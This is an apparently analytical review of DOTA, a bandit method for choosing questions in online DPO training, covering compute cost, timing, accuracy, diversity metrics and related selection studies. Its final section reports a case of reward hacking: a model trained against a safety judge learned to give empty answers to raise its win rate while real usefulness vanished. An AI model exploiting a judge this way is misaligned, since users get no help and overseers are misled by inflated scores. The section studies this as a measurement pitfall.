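As a separate check, a rule of thumb for counting operations gives shares of $G$ within 2 points of the estimates from the totals. For each token, a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter and a backward pass takes about 4. Generation and scoring each need one forward pass. Training needs a forward and a backward pass through the target model and a forward pass through the reference model, or 8 operations per parameter. DOTA's reward model has 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3-8B, each answer token therefore takes 16 billion operations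 to generate, 16 billion to score and 64 billion to train on, so the share of $G$ is 33 percent. For Qwen-3-4B, the same calculation gives 43 percent.

For Qwen-3-1.7B, the rule gives 59 percent instead of 37, because the reward model is almost five times as large as the target model and scoring an answer takes more operations than writing it. By this rule, top-scoring selection should take about 4.5 EFLOPs, but the reported figure is 3.5. That figure may leave out part of the scoring, in which case the bandit saves more compute on the smallest model than it appears to from the table.

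### Where the threefold saving comes from

On Llama-3-8B, the bandit uses 3.3 times fewer operations than using the full pool, and uniform selection uses 3.4 times fewer. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from using only 30 percent of the questions, which requires no bandit. With 50 percent of the questions, either method would save about half of the operations.

Top-scoring selection also saves the 9.0 EFLOPs that come from training on fewer pairs, but the bandit saves another 4.8 by not generating and scoring answers that it would then discard. This lets it select by score with almost as little compute as uniform selection. Whether that is useful depends on accuracy, which was lower with uniform selection in the DOTA experiments.

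Bandit selection uses 0.15 EFLOPs more than uniform selection for Llama-3-8B (3 percent), 0.13 more for Qwen-3-4B (4 percent) and 0.12 more for Qwen-3-1.7B (7 percent). The extra compute hardly changes with the size of the target model, probably because much of it goes into tuning the embedding model and embedding the questions. The percentages are imprecise, because for two of the models the reported compute for uniform selection differs from 30 percent of the full compute by 0.12 and 0.14 EFLOPs, about as much as the extra compute. A selection rule can also change the total by favouring questions with longer or shorter answers.

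PFP adds almost no compute if the software can reuse the log-probabilities from generation. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, warn that the programs for generation and training may assign different log-probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical weights. These differences probably have little effect on a cluster average. A developer could remove them by running the answers through the target model again, which would take about 1 EFLOP for Llama-3-8B and raise DOTA's total compute by 17 percent.

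### Operations and time

Generation often takes most of the time, even though training uses most of the operations. *OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) timed online DPO with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight A100 GPUs, allowing answers of up to 512 tokens and tuning the batch sizes to use the GPUs well. Generation took 71.8 percent of the time, training 28.1 percent and reward scoring 0.1 percent.

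The difference arises because a model writes an answer one token at a time, and the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory for each new token. At 16 bits each, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes. Suppose a GPU can read 2 terabytes per second and perform 300 trillion operations per second. Reading the weights then takes 8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds. The GPU could compute the next token for about 150 answers in the time it takes to read the weights once, so with far fewer answers in progress it spends most of its time waiting for memory. In training and reward scoring, the whole answer already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. *SortedRL* (2026) also identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed.

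The 0.1 percent figure for scoring looks too low. The reward model in the OPTune experiments had the same architecture as the target model, so training should need about four times as many operations as scoring, yet training took 281 times as long. Even if scoring had taken a quarter as long as training, generation would still have accounted for 67 percent of the time.

The next table applies OPTune's time shares to the same four strategies. It is only a rough guide to DOTA, which used different models and software.

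| Strategy | Operations, Llama-3-8B | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 100% | 100% |
| Top-scoring selection | 55% | 80% |
| Uniform selection | 29% | 30% |
| Bandit | 30% | 30% or more |

Top-scoring selection saves almost half of the operations but only a fifth of the time. Choosing questions before generation is therefore more valuable than it appears from the operation counts. The bandit's time is a minimum, calculated as if the bandit generated answers as efficiently as the other strategies.

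More recent timings come from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where answers tend to be longer. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49 percent of the time with ordinary answers and 58 percent with long chains of reasoning. They cite earlier measurements of roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and over 90 percent, and attribute their lower figures to shorter answers. The share was 64 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model in *EfficientRollout* (2026), 65 percent on average across four training algorithms in *SRT* (2026), and 62 percent with a limit of 16,000 tokens in *TAILROLL* (2026).

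Better software can reduce the share of time spent on generation. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes a system for online DPO that uses a dedicated program for generation and runs up to 2.5 times as fast as an implementation in TRL, the library OPTune was built on. If generation alone became 2.5 times as fast in OPTune's setup, its share would fall from 72 to 50 percent.

The savings also depend on how many answers the training loop samples per question. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes a language model for which 16 answers were sampled per question to form one preference pair. Sampling 16 answers instead of two requires eight times as much generation and scoring but the same amount of training. With the split for Llama-3-8B, top-scoring selection would then save only 13 percent of the operations, while uniform selection would still save 70 percent.

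Scoring can also be slow with a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score, whereas an ordinary reward model reads each answer in a single pass. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) points out that scoring then needs substantial GPU resources of its own. Top-scoring selection would require generating this reasoning for every answer in the pool.

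Generation doesn't always take the most time, though. In the single-GPU experiments of *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), ordinary GRPO spent most of its time on its many training updates. In a setup like this, top-scoring selection would achieve most of the possible time saving by training on fewer pairs, and the bandit would add less to that saving. Running the questions through a network that helps choose among them also added about a tenth to the training time in those experiments.

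### Picking clusters one at a time

As printed, DOTA's algorithm picks one cluster, waits for all of that cluster's answers and scores, and then picks the next. This can make generation much slower, even though the number of operations per answer stays the same.

With 128 questions per pick, as in the earlier example, each round produces 256 answers. Each of the eight GPUs would handle 32 answers, although it could handle about 150 in the same time. If every answer has 500 tokens and each token takes 8 milliseconds, a round takes 4 seconds and the 469 rounds of an iteration take 31 minutes. Uniform selection can draw all its questions at the start and keep 1,200 answers in progress, so it would finish in about 7 minutes. The real gap would be smaller, because reading stored intermediate results for every answer slows down large batches. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports the same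 basic pattern for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, where generation time grew in proportion to batch size only above a certain threshold. Cutting a batch below that threshold therefore saves less time than the reduction in answers would suggest.

Uneven answer lengths make the waiting worse. In a batch that *EfficientRollout* examined, half of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B were complete after 13 seconds and 99 percent after 30, but the last one took 88. Generation software can use the free capacity for other questions, but a bandit that picks one cluster at a time supplies none until the last answer arrives. The delay would probably be shorter in preference training, where answers are usually shorter and a length limit can cut off the slowest ones.

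If picking one cluster at a time doubled the generation time per answer, the bandit would take an estimated 72 percent longer than uniform selection, instead of 3 percent, based on OPTune's time shares. If generation took 3.3 times as long, the bandit would take as long as top-scoring selection. Zhang and colleagues measured operations, not time, so their results can't rule out such a slowdown.

A related experiment shows how much larger batches can speed up generation. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates several answers to a question and decides after each one whether another is worth the compute. When it generated answers one at a time, it averaged 15.8 answers per question. With batches of eight, it averaged 19.4 answers and used 65 percent more memory, but ran 2.85 times as fast. Deciding less often led to some unnecessary answers, but better use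 of the hardware saved more time than they added.

DOTA could similarly pick several clusters per round and generate their answers together. The paper's overview describes selecting a set of clusters, so the code may already do this. With eight clusters of 128 questions each, a round would produce 2,048 answers, and an iteration would need 59 rounds instead of 469.

Picking several clusters per round delays the bandit's feedback. In the worked example with four clusters, DOTA's next four picks were B, A, A and B. Picking the two top-scoring clusters together, twice in a row, would produce the same four batches. Picking all four together would use half of the answers on C and D, the two worst clusters. The number of clusters per round therefore has to stay small relative to the total, and eight out of 125 should be safe.

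Another solution is to let rounds overlap. When the queue of questions runs low, the bandit picks another cluster using the scores that have arrived, before every answer is finished. It should count unfinished batches as picks, or it may keep choosing the same cluster while it waits for results. Gholipour and colleagues warn that overlapping generation with training can bring in answers from older versions of the model. Overlapping rounds within a DOTA iteration avoids this problem because the target model doesn't change until the quota is full, so only the cluster averages would be slightly out of date.

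## Accuracy and diversity against uniform and top-scoring selection

At a budget of 30 percent, DOTA uses about as much computation as uniform selection and a little over half as much as top-scoring selection. It is therefore worth using if it trains a clearly better model than uniform selection does and loses little accuracy compared with top-scoring selection.

### The main experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared the selection methods on the same three target models as in the warm-up tests. They used questions from HH-RLHF, a budget of 30 percent and three iterations. They chose Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model because it ranked first on RewardBench 2.

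Five of the nine objective benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, DROP, AGIEval and KOR-Bench), two test mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), and two test programming (HumanEval and LCB). The four sets of open-ended prompts are AlpacaBench, Evol-Instruct, RewardBench and UltraFeedback. Every result is the average of three runs.

| Score and target model | Before training | Uniform | Top-scoring | Bandit | Full pool |
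|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, Llama-3-8B | 36.69 | 39.25 | 42.74 | 42.79 | 42.43 |
| Objective, Qwen-3-4B | 44.28 | 49.44 | 52.82 | 52.60 | 52.90 |
| Objective, Qwen-3-1.7B | 40.97 | 42.89 | 45.78 | 45.57 | 45.79 |
| Open-ended, Llama-3-8B | – | 57.21 | 61.77 | 61.88 | 61.95 |
| Open-ended, Qwen-3-4B | – | 69.20 | 72.98 | 73.00 | 72.68 |
| Open-ended, Qwen-3-1.7B | – | 69.21 | 73.25 | 72.93 | 73.72 |

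The bandit beats uniform selection by 2.7 to 3.5 points on objective tasks and by 3.7 to 4.7 points on open-ended ones. It leads on each of the 13 benchmarks for all three models, by 1.1 to 6.9 points. On objective tasks, uniform selection still gains 42 percent as much as the bandit for Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-1.7B, and 62 percent as much for Qwen-3-4B.

The bandit scores higher than top-scoring selection on three of the six averages and lower on the other three, and no difference is larger than 0.32 points. The full pool scores higher than the bandit on four of the six.

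Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread between their three runs, so it is unclear how large a difference has to be to be meaningful. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), another study of selection in online DPO, does report the variance between runs. Suppose the averages vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two three-run averages then has a standard error of about 0.4. The bandit's lead over uniform selection would be more than six standard errors on every row, while its differences from top-scoring selection would all be smaller than one. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the lead over uniform selection would still be more than three standard errors.

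Some of the printed averages are also slightly wrong. The nine objective results for Llama-3-8B with uniform selection average 39.35, not 39.25, and those for the full pool average 42.32, not 42.43. For Qwen-3-1.7B with the bandit, the average should be 45.50, not 45.57. These corrections don't change the order of the methods, but they are about as large as some of the gaps between the bandit and top-scoring selection.

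Zhang and colleagues claim more than these results support. They write that DOTA outperforms all baselines on all tasks, and that selecting 30 percent of the questions works better than using the whole pool for every model. But for Qwen-3-1.7B, the whole pool beats both DOTA and top-scoring selection on both averages. Their more cautious claim, that DOTA reaches comparable accuracy with a third of the computation, fits the table well.

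Training on the full pool is the same as uniform selection at 100 percent, so uniform selection reaches roughly the bandit's accuracy somewhere between 30 and 100 percent. The table doesn't show where, so it doesn't establish that uniform selection would need three times as much computation to catch up. If uniform selection caught up at 50 percent, DOTA would save about 40 percent of the computation, not two thirds.

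Before preference training, Qwen-3-1.7B oddly outscores the larger Qwen-3-4B on both GSM8K (30.46 against 28.98) and MATH (24.96 against 19.56). Perhaps the evaluation software often failed to recognize the larger model's answers. If so, part of the later improvement could come from learning to present answers in the expected form. That would affect all the selection methods, though not necessarily equally.

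DOTA's lead over earlier selection methods is smaller than its lead over uniform selection. *Less is More*, the strongest of these methods, scored 0.8 to 1.2 points below DOTA on objective tasks and 1.3 to 1.9 points below it on open-ended ones. Curry-DPO, which trains on pairs in order of their reward gap, beat uniform selection by less than 0.2 points on every average. The paper describes this order inconsistently, as running both from small gaps to large ones and from easy pairs to hard ones, although a small gap usually makes a pair harder. Curry-DPO's poor result here is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

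### A weaker reward model, other judges and other questions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether DOTA depends on an excellent reward model by replacing theirs with Starling-RM-7B-alpha, whose scores match human preferences less closely. The table gives the new open-ended scores.

| Selection | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 56.28 | 67.32 | 67.03 | 63.54 |
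| *Less is More* | 58.47 | 69.96 | 68.23 | 65.55 |
| Top-scoring | 59.56 | 71.71 | 71.21 | 67.49 |
| Bandit | 59.69 | 71.76 | 71.37 | 67.61 |

Both uniform selection and the bandit lost about 1.7 points on average, so the bandit's lead stayed at 4.1 points. This is good evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on one reward model. It is weaker evidence against a shared bias towards long answers, because the test reports no objective scores, which that bias would affect less.

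A second check used three judges, Gemini-3-Pro, Grok-4-Base and GPT-5.1, to score the open-ended answers. The average score was 57.09 for uniform selection, 61.76 for top-scoring selection, 61.78 for the bandit and 61.83 for the full pool. The table doesn't name the target model, but the scores are close to the original ones for Llama-3-8B. The bandit's advantage over uniform selection is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's bias, though all three judges could favor longer answers.

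Zhang and colleagues also compared the language models' judgments with human majority votes on 300 pairs of answers. They report four agreement rates between 96.7 and 97.9 percent, which are unusually high for open-ended answers. No whole number of pairs out of 300 gives 97.9 percent, so that comparison may have left some pairs out. The agreement supports using language models as judges here, but the sample is too small to detect a bias that affects only a few percent of comparisons.

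They also tested other question pools by training Qwen-3-4B on 20, 30 and 50 percent of UltraChat-200k and UltraFeedback. They report that DOTA beat the other selection methods at every percentage and, at 30 percent, came close to the results of training on the full pool. The results appear only in charts, so the margins are hard to judge. One of the four open-ended test sets also comes from UltraFeedback, so if the scores include it, they are a less independent test of training on that pool.

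### Different ways to spend the same budget

The main experiment shows that selecting by PFP helps but can't show whether the bandit is needed. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running simpler selection rules with the same budget. They report the results as objective scores.

| Rule | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform selection | 39.25 | 49.44 | 42.89 |
| Equal number from every cluster | 39.65 | 49.51 | 43.27 |
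| Greedy cluster selection | 40.87 | 50.73 | 43.30 |
| Best clusters with periodic exploration | 41.05 | 51.14 | 44.23 |
| Bandit | 42.79 | 52.60 | 45.57 |

Taking the same number of questions from every cluster improves on uniform selection by at most 0.4 points, so covering the clusters evenly does little by itself. Greedy cluster selection improves on uniform selection by 0.4 to 1.6 points. The bandit gains about 2 points more, which is the best evidence in the paper that exploration matters.

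The fourth rule mostly samples the clusters with the highest average PFP and occasionally samples the others at random. It closes only 9 percent of the gap between greedy selection and the bandit for Llama-3-8B, 22 percent for Qwen-3-4B and 41 percent for Qwen-3-1.7B. Its performance depends on how many clusters count as the best and how often it explores the others. Zhang and colleagues note that exploring too often wastes the budget and exploring too rarely makes the data less diverse. They don't report the settings they used, so a better-tuned version might come closer to the bandit.

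They attribute the weakness of greedy selection to a lack of diversity. Another possible cause is that greedy selection abandons good clusters after an unlucky first batch, which would lower the training set's average PFP. If diversity is the problem, greedy selection's pairs should have a PFP as high as the bandit's but come from fewer kinds of questions, whereas if unlucky first batches are the problem, their PFP should be lower than the bandit's. A log of the selected pairs would be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

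The bandit's accuracy gain over uniform selection has to come from which questions it picks more often, not from diversity, because a uniform draw already reflects the variety of the whole pool.

### Why top-scoring selection keeps up

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier methods make the model overfit by judging pairs one at a time, without regard to diversity. Top-scoring selection by PFP works this way, yet it does as well as the bandit. This seems to contradict the argument, but top-scoring selection may produce varied data even though it does not select for diversity.

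In the earlier example, differences between clusters account for 10 percent of the variance in PFP. If there are 125 clusters of equal size, keeping the top 30 percent of all pairs keeps about 41 percent of a cluster whose average is one standard deviation above the mean, 29 percent of an average cluster, and 19 percent of a cluster one standard deviation below the mean. High-scoring pairs occur in nearly every cluster, so the training set covers nearly all topics. A rule that picks whole clusters could fill the same quota from about 38 of them.

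The tie is harder to reconcile with PFP as a measure of value. In the same example, taking the best individual pairs raises the average PFP about three times as much as taking the best clusters. If a higher PFP always meant a more useful pair, top-scoring selection should win clearly. DOTA's clusters may separate high scores from low ones much better than the clusters in the example do. Alternatively, a moderate preference for high PFP may capture most of the benefit, and the most extreme pairs may add little because they are too hard, wrongly labelled, or very different in length. In that case, a bandit would lose little by taking ordinary pairs from a useful cluster. Reporting each training set's average PFP next to the accuracy would help decide between these explanations.

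### Measuring diversity directly

Zhang and colleagues don't measure how diverse their training sets are. When a selection rule produces a worse model, they infer that the data it selected were less diverse, then use that lack of diversity to explain why the model is worse. To avoid this circular reasoning, they would need a measure of diversity that doesn't depend on accuracy.

The simplest one for a bandit is the effective number of clusters. If a share $p_j$ of the training set comes from cluster $j$, it is

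$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big).$$

The sum with its minus sign is the entropy of the shares. *The Vendi Score* (2022) traces this definition to ecology, where the clusters are species. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a value of $h$ means the system is as diverse as one with $h$ equally common species.

| Shares of four clusters | Entropy | Effective number |
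|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 45%, 30%, 15%, 10% | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 1.2 |

For the second row, the four terms are 0.36, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.23. Without rounding, they add up to about 1.24, and raising $e$ to that sum gives about 3.4. All three training sets contain questions from four clusters, so simply counting clusters would rate them as equally diverse.

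In the example with 125 equal clusters, a uniform draw has an effective number of clusters of about 125, top-scoring selection about 117, and a rule that empties one cluster after another about 38. DOTA's value could be anywhere between 38 and 125. Calculating it requires only the number of pairs from each cluster, which the system already records.

The effective number covers only two of the three parts of diversity described in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026). It reflects variety, which is the number of categories, and balance, which is how evenly the items are spread over them. It does not reflect disparity, which is how different the categories are from one another. Equal shares of questions about Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript therefore give a value of 4, and so do equal shares about Python, cooking, tax law and poetry.

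Measures based on embedding distances can account for disparity, but the most popular one, average pairwise distance, can mislead. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, point out that a set can have a large average distance even if it consists of a few tight, widely separated groups. They instead use the similarity matrix's determinant, which falls to zero when some items duplicate others. The Vendi Score divides the same matrix by the number of items and takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues, which gives an effective number of completely dissimilar items.

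The table compares two invented sets of four questions. The first contains two unrelated questions, each appearing twice. The second contains four different questions, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

| Set | Average distance | Determinant | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions, each twice | 0.67 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Four partly similar questions | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2.9 |

The set with duplicates scores as more diverse by average distance but less diverse by the other two measures. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained a language model to recommend cities to travellers. When they measured diversity by average distance, two cities dominated the recommendations, but the model named a much wider range when they used the determinant. They studied the diversity of a model's answers, but the same mathematics applies to training questions.

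The plain determinant wouldn't work for a whole DOTA training set, though, because DOTA's embeddings have 1,024 components and the determinant of a matrix of their inner products is zero for any set with more than 1,024 questions. Chen and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix to avoid values near zero, which would also work here. The Vendi Score works without this change, although with these embeddings it can't exceed 1,024.

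Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, changing variety, balance or disparity while holding the other two fixed. Several measures detected all three better than average pairwise distance did. Graph Entropy did best overall, and disparity was the hardest to detect. A developer checking DOTA's diversity should therefore use more than one measure. Calculating them with an embedding model other than DOTA's would also be fairer, because DOTA spreads its picks over its own clusters and would tend to look diverse under its own model.

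The next step would be to relate diversity to accuracy. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) does this for supervised fine-tuning by correlating each diversity measure with the performance of the trained models. Training on one set of 10,000 examples took about an hour on four or eight H100 GPUs, so such a study is affordable. But Su and colleagues warn that a correlation doesn't prove that a measure captures diversity, since the measure may also pick up something else that improves performance. For DOTA, the obvious confounder is PFP. A developer could build several training sets with the same average PFP but different effective numbers of clusters, and compare the resulting models.

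### Selection with and without a diversity term

Experiments with other selection methods give more direct evidence that diversity matters. The clearest evidence comes from *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Despite its name, the method selects supervised fine-tuning examples for models that process images and text, not preference pairs.

Data-DPO first estimates how quickly the target model learns from each example. It makes one training step on a batch of 1,024 examples, records how much the loss on each one falls, and then restores the original model. After 16 such steps, it trains a small network on comparisons between examples to predict which ones the target model learns from fastest. The final selection adds three numbers between 0 and 1:

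- the predicted preference of the target model,
- a quality rating from another model,
- a diversity term, which is 1 minus the example's highest cosine similarity to anything already in the set, with negative similarities counted as zero.

The method picks the example with the highest sum, updates the diversity terms and repeats. If an example has a similarity of 0.9 to one already in the set, its diversity term is 0.1, so it needs very high scores on the other two terms to be picked.

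Sun and colleagues tested each combination by selecting 10 percent of Vision-Flan, a collection of 186,000 examples, and training LLaVA-v1.5-7B on that subset. They report results as percentages of the model's performance when trained on all the data.

| Basis for selection | Relative performance |
|---|---|
| Target model's preference | 92.33 |
| Preference and quality | 93.25 |
| Random choice | 95.30 |
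| Preference and diversity | 99.26 |
| Quality and diversity | 100.21 |
| All three | 102.63 |

Selecting by the target model's preference alone was worse than random choice. Sun and colleagues think that the preference score favours examples the model can learn quickly, and that these come from a narrow, easy part of the data. Adding the diversity term raised the result by 6.9 points. Once selection also accounted for diversity and quality, the preference score added another 2.4 points.

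Chance probably accounts for a point or two of these differences. Random choice reached 92.96 with 5 percent of the data, 95.30 with 10 percent and 93.82 with 15 percent, but more data should not make a model worse. The 3-point loss from using preference alone is therefore less certain than the 6.9-point gain from diversity.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to DOTA. Data-DPO's preference score favours examples that are easy to learn, while PFP favours pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Data-DPO's budget was also smaller. A selection of 10 percent of the data can come from a tenth of the topics, but a selection of 30 percent has to cover at least three tenths. This may be another reason why top-scoring selection did well in the DOTA experiments. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) scores each question by how much the preference probability varies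 between pairs of answers. Training on the top half consistently gave better results than training on a random half, without any diversity term. This is consistent with the budget explanation, because a selection of half the questions can't be very narrow.

Like a bandit, weighted random sampling can keep data varied while favouring high scores. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026), a method for training image generators on preferences, draws prompts at random, with higher probabilities for those that look more useful. It measures usefulness by the size of the gradient that a prompt's images produce. This is the quantity PFP was supposed to approximate, and SPROUT gets it as a by-product of training. A separate model learns to predict the gradient size from a prompt's text alone, which extends the measure to the rest of the pool, including prompts that have never produced an image.

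SPROUT scales these predictions to acceptance probabilities and goes through the pool in random order until the batch is full. A prompt with a probability of 0.9 is three times as likely to be accepted as one with 0.3 when its turn comes, and a minimum probability ensures that every prompt has some chance of being accepted. Hu and colleagues chose this rule because taking only the highest scores would limit the batch to a narrow range of prompts. In tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPROUT reached uniform selection's best score with about 44 percent of the training iterations, based on the average curve of three runs. The DOTA paper lacks this kind of comparison at equal accuracy. The random acceptance rule could also work with language models, where it would avoid both fixed clusters and DOTA's scale-dependent bonus.

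Choosing the mix of topics in advance can also improve on a near-uniform draw. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the language model of that name, started from a nearly uniform sample of 100,000 preference examples, which it calls a strong baseline, and measured how pairs from each subject area affected the model. It then built nine mixes by hand, which did better than the random sample. However, the effects of individual topics were hard to predict. For example, adding more programming questions made the model worse at programming. A bandit that gives more of its budget to whatever the model finds difficult could make the same mistake, and a high PFP for the programming clusters would not reveal the problem.

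## Other experiments that compare selection with random choice

The evidence that DOTA beats uniform selection comes from the team that built it. Three other experiments compare selected questions or preference pairs with random ones. None uses a bandit, and their results are less favourable to selection.

### Regenerating only the answers with low scores

OPTune saves computation by reusing old answers. Chen and colleagues drew 48,000 questions from UltraChat and started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, an open model already trained to follow instructions. In the first iteration, the model answers every question twice. Before each later iteration, OPTune ranks the questions by the reward-model scores of their current answers and generates new answers only for the lowest-ranked 30, 50 or 70 percent. The other questions keep their old answers, so every iteration still trains on all 48,000 answer pairs.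 As a control, Chen and colleagues generated new answers for the same share of questions, chosen at random.

With GPT-4 as the judge, OPTune did better than the random control at equal shares, but the margins appear only in charts. After the third iteration, Chen and colleagues also measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on four benchmarks (HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K).

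| Questions regenerated | AlpacaEval 2 | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.43% | 56.82 |
| 50%, lowest scores | 15.63% | 56.91 |
| 50%, random | 15.28% | 57.31 |
| 70%, lowest scores | 16.45% | 57.65 |
| 70%, random | 15.39% | 57.27 |

OPTune beats random choice on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.4 and 1.1 points. With 805 questions, a win rate of 16 percent has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so neither lead is convincing. On the benchmarks, OPTune is 0.4 points ahead at 70 percent and 0.4 points behind at 50 percent, mostly because it lost 2 points on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues motivate OPTune by reporting that randomly regenerating half the answers made the model much worse in preliminary tests, but in this table it barely lowers the scores.

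Chen and colleagues also asked eight students to compare answers. The students preferred OPTune to the random control in 24.07 percent of ratings, preferred the control in 14.81 percent, and saw no difference in the rest. The paper reports 200 ratings for this comparison, but those percentages can't come from 200 ratings. They fit 54 ratings exactly (13 wins, 8 losses and 33 ties), or a multiple of 54. OPTune's lead would be about two standard errors with 200 ratings, but only about one with 54.

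Training was 1.27 to 1.56 times as fast as with full regeneration. Generation took 71.8 percent of the time, so regenerating 70 percent of the answers should give a speed-up of 1.27, and regenerating half should give 1.56. The whole speed-up therefore comes from generating fewer answers, and regenerating the same number of randomly chosen answers would be just as fast.

### Regression to the mean

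OPTune is based on a measurement of which questions produce the most reward gain. Chen and colleagues divided the questions into two halves by the score of the better answer, then compared those scores with the scores one iteration later. The lower half accounted for 68.6 percent of the total gain. They took this as a sign that low-scoring questions have more room for improvement.

Some of this difference would appear without any training. Suppose a model's answers to every question score 4 or 8 with equal probability. The lower half then consists of questions whose answers happened to score 4. If the same model answers every question again, the average score in the lower half rises by 2, to 6, and the average in the upper half falls by 2. This is regression to the mean, in which an extreme result that is partly due to luck tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

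Now suppose that training raises the score of every question by the same amount $g$, and that luck alone would raise the lower half by $d$ and reduce the upper half by $d$. The lower half's share of the total gain is

$$\frac{g + d}{(g + d) + (g - d)} = \frac{g + d}{2g}.$$

This equals 68.6 percent when $d$ is 0.37 times $g$. If training adds 2.7 points to every question's score, a luck effect of 1 point is enough to produce the whole split. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, luck has that effect when it accounts for a quarter of the variance. In the HelpSteer ratings, about three quarters of the variance lay between answers to the same question.

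Chen and colleagues could have separated the two effects by having the model answer all the questions a second time before training. Any rise in the lower half's scores between the two sets of answers would be due to luck alone, and they could subtract it from the later gain. Without that control, the 68.6 percent is weak evidence that the model learns more from questions with low scores.

OPTune could still benefit from luck, because it keeps the lucky answers and redraws the unlucky ones. In the example, regenerating the lower half leaves half of the questions at 8 and brings the rest to an average of 6. The overall average is then 7, compared with 6 if everything is regenerated. This may be why the 70 percent version did better than full regeneration. If so, the advantage comes from training on better answers, as it would if the model wrote more answers to each question and kept the best.

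A bandit that chooses among clusters mostly avoids this problem. In the earlier example, cluster averages had a standard deviation of 16, and the average of one batch of 128 pairs had a standard error of 4.2, so luck accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in first-batch averages. A cluster that scores 20 points above the mean on its first batch should score about 18.7 points above it on the next.

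### Entropy and margin in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a version of APL, which Lin and colleagues class as a heuristic method, in an online DPO loop. The target model first writes several answers to each question in a batch. APL keeps the questions with the highest answer entropy, then keeps the answer pairs from those questions with the largest absolute implicit reward margin. A judge labels these pairs, and the optimizer trains on them. In the control, the judge labels random pairs instead. Selection happens after the answers are generated, so it can reduce the number of labels but not the number of answers.

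The experiment covers harmlessness and helpfulness questions from HH-RLHF and general instructions from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples for each. The target models are Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. All training uses LoRA, and each result is the average of three runs. The judges are DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Beaver, a reward model for safety; a strong Skywork model; and three versions of GPT-5. The main measure is the trained model's win rate against the model it started from, according to the judge in use.

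| Judge | Comparisons | APL has the higher win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 3 | 3 |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 10 |

Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs, but with GPT-5, random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B trained on randomly selected data beat its starting point in 53 to 58 percent of comparisons. With APL the figure was 49 to 52 percent, so training hardly improved the model.

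*Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes this to strong pretraining. If the target model already has most of the knowledge it needs and generates its own answers, almost any sample of pairs is useful, and a random one is also varied. The two scores may also explain the result. Entropy favours long answers and questions with many equally good wordings. A large margin of either sign means that training has already moved the model strongly towards one of the answers. If the judge's label matches that answer, the pair has a small gradient weight and teaches little, whereas a conflicting label has a large weight but a high risk of being wrong. The experiment tested no other selection method, so it can't show whether a better score would have helped.

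APL also took 20.2 times as long as random selection. One cycle of collecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time goes into generating candidate answers and computing their entropy and margins. Storing the log-probabilities during generation would save only part of that time.

### Win rate against benchmark accuracy

*Random Is Hard to Beat* also measures the average change in accuracy on seven benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. With weak judges, the win rate could rise while accuracy fell. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on random pairs with DeBERTa as the judge for harmlessness, reached a win rate of 98 percent but lost 5.3 points of accuracy. Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering in one run with the Beaver judge.

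| Training step | Average answer length | Empty answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 characters | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | – |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | – |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | – |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | over 70% |

A safety judge probably preferred empty answers because they contain nothing harmful. A developer who watched only the win rate would have thought the model was steadily improving. Selection experiments therefore need a measure that doesn't come from the judge. DOTA's scores also rose on tasks with fixed answers, which don't need a judge.

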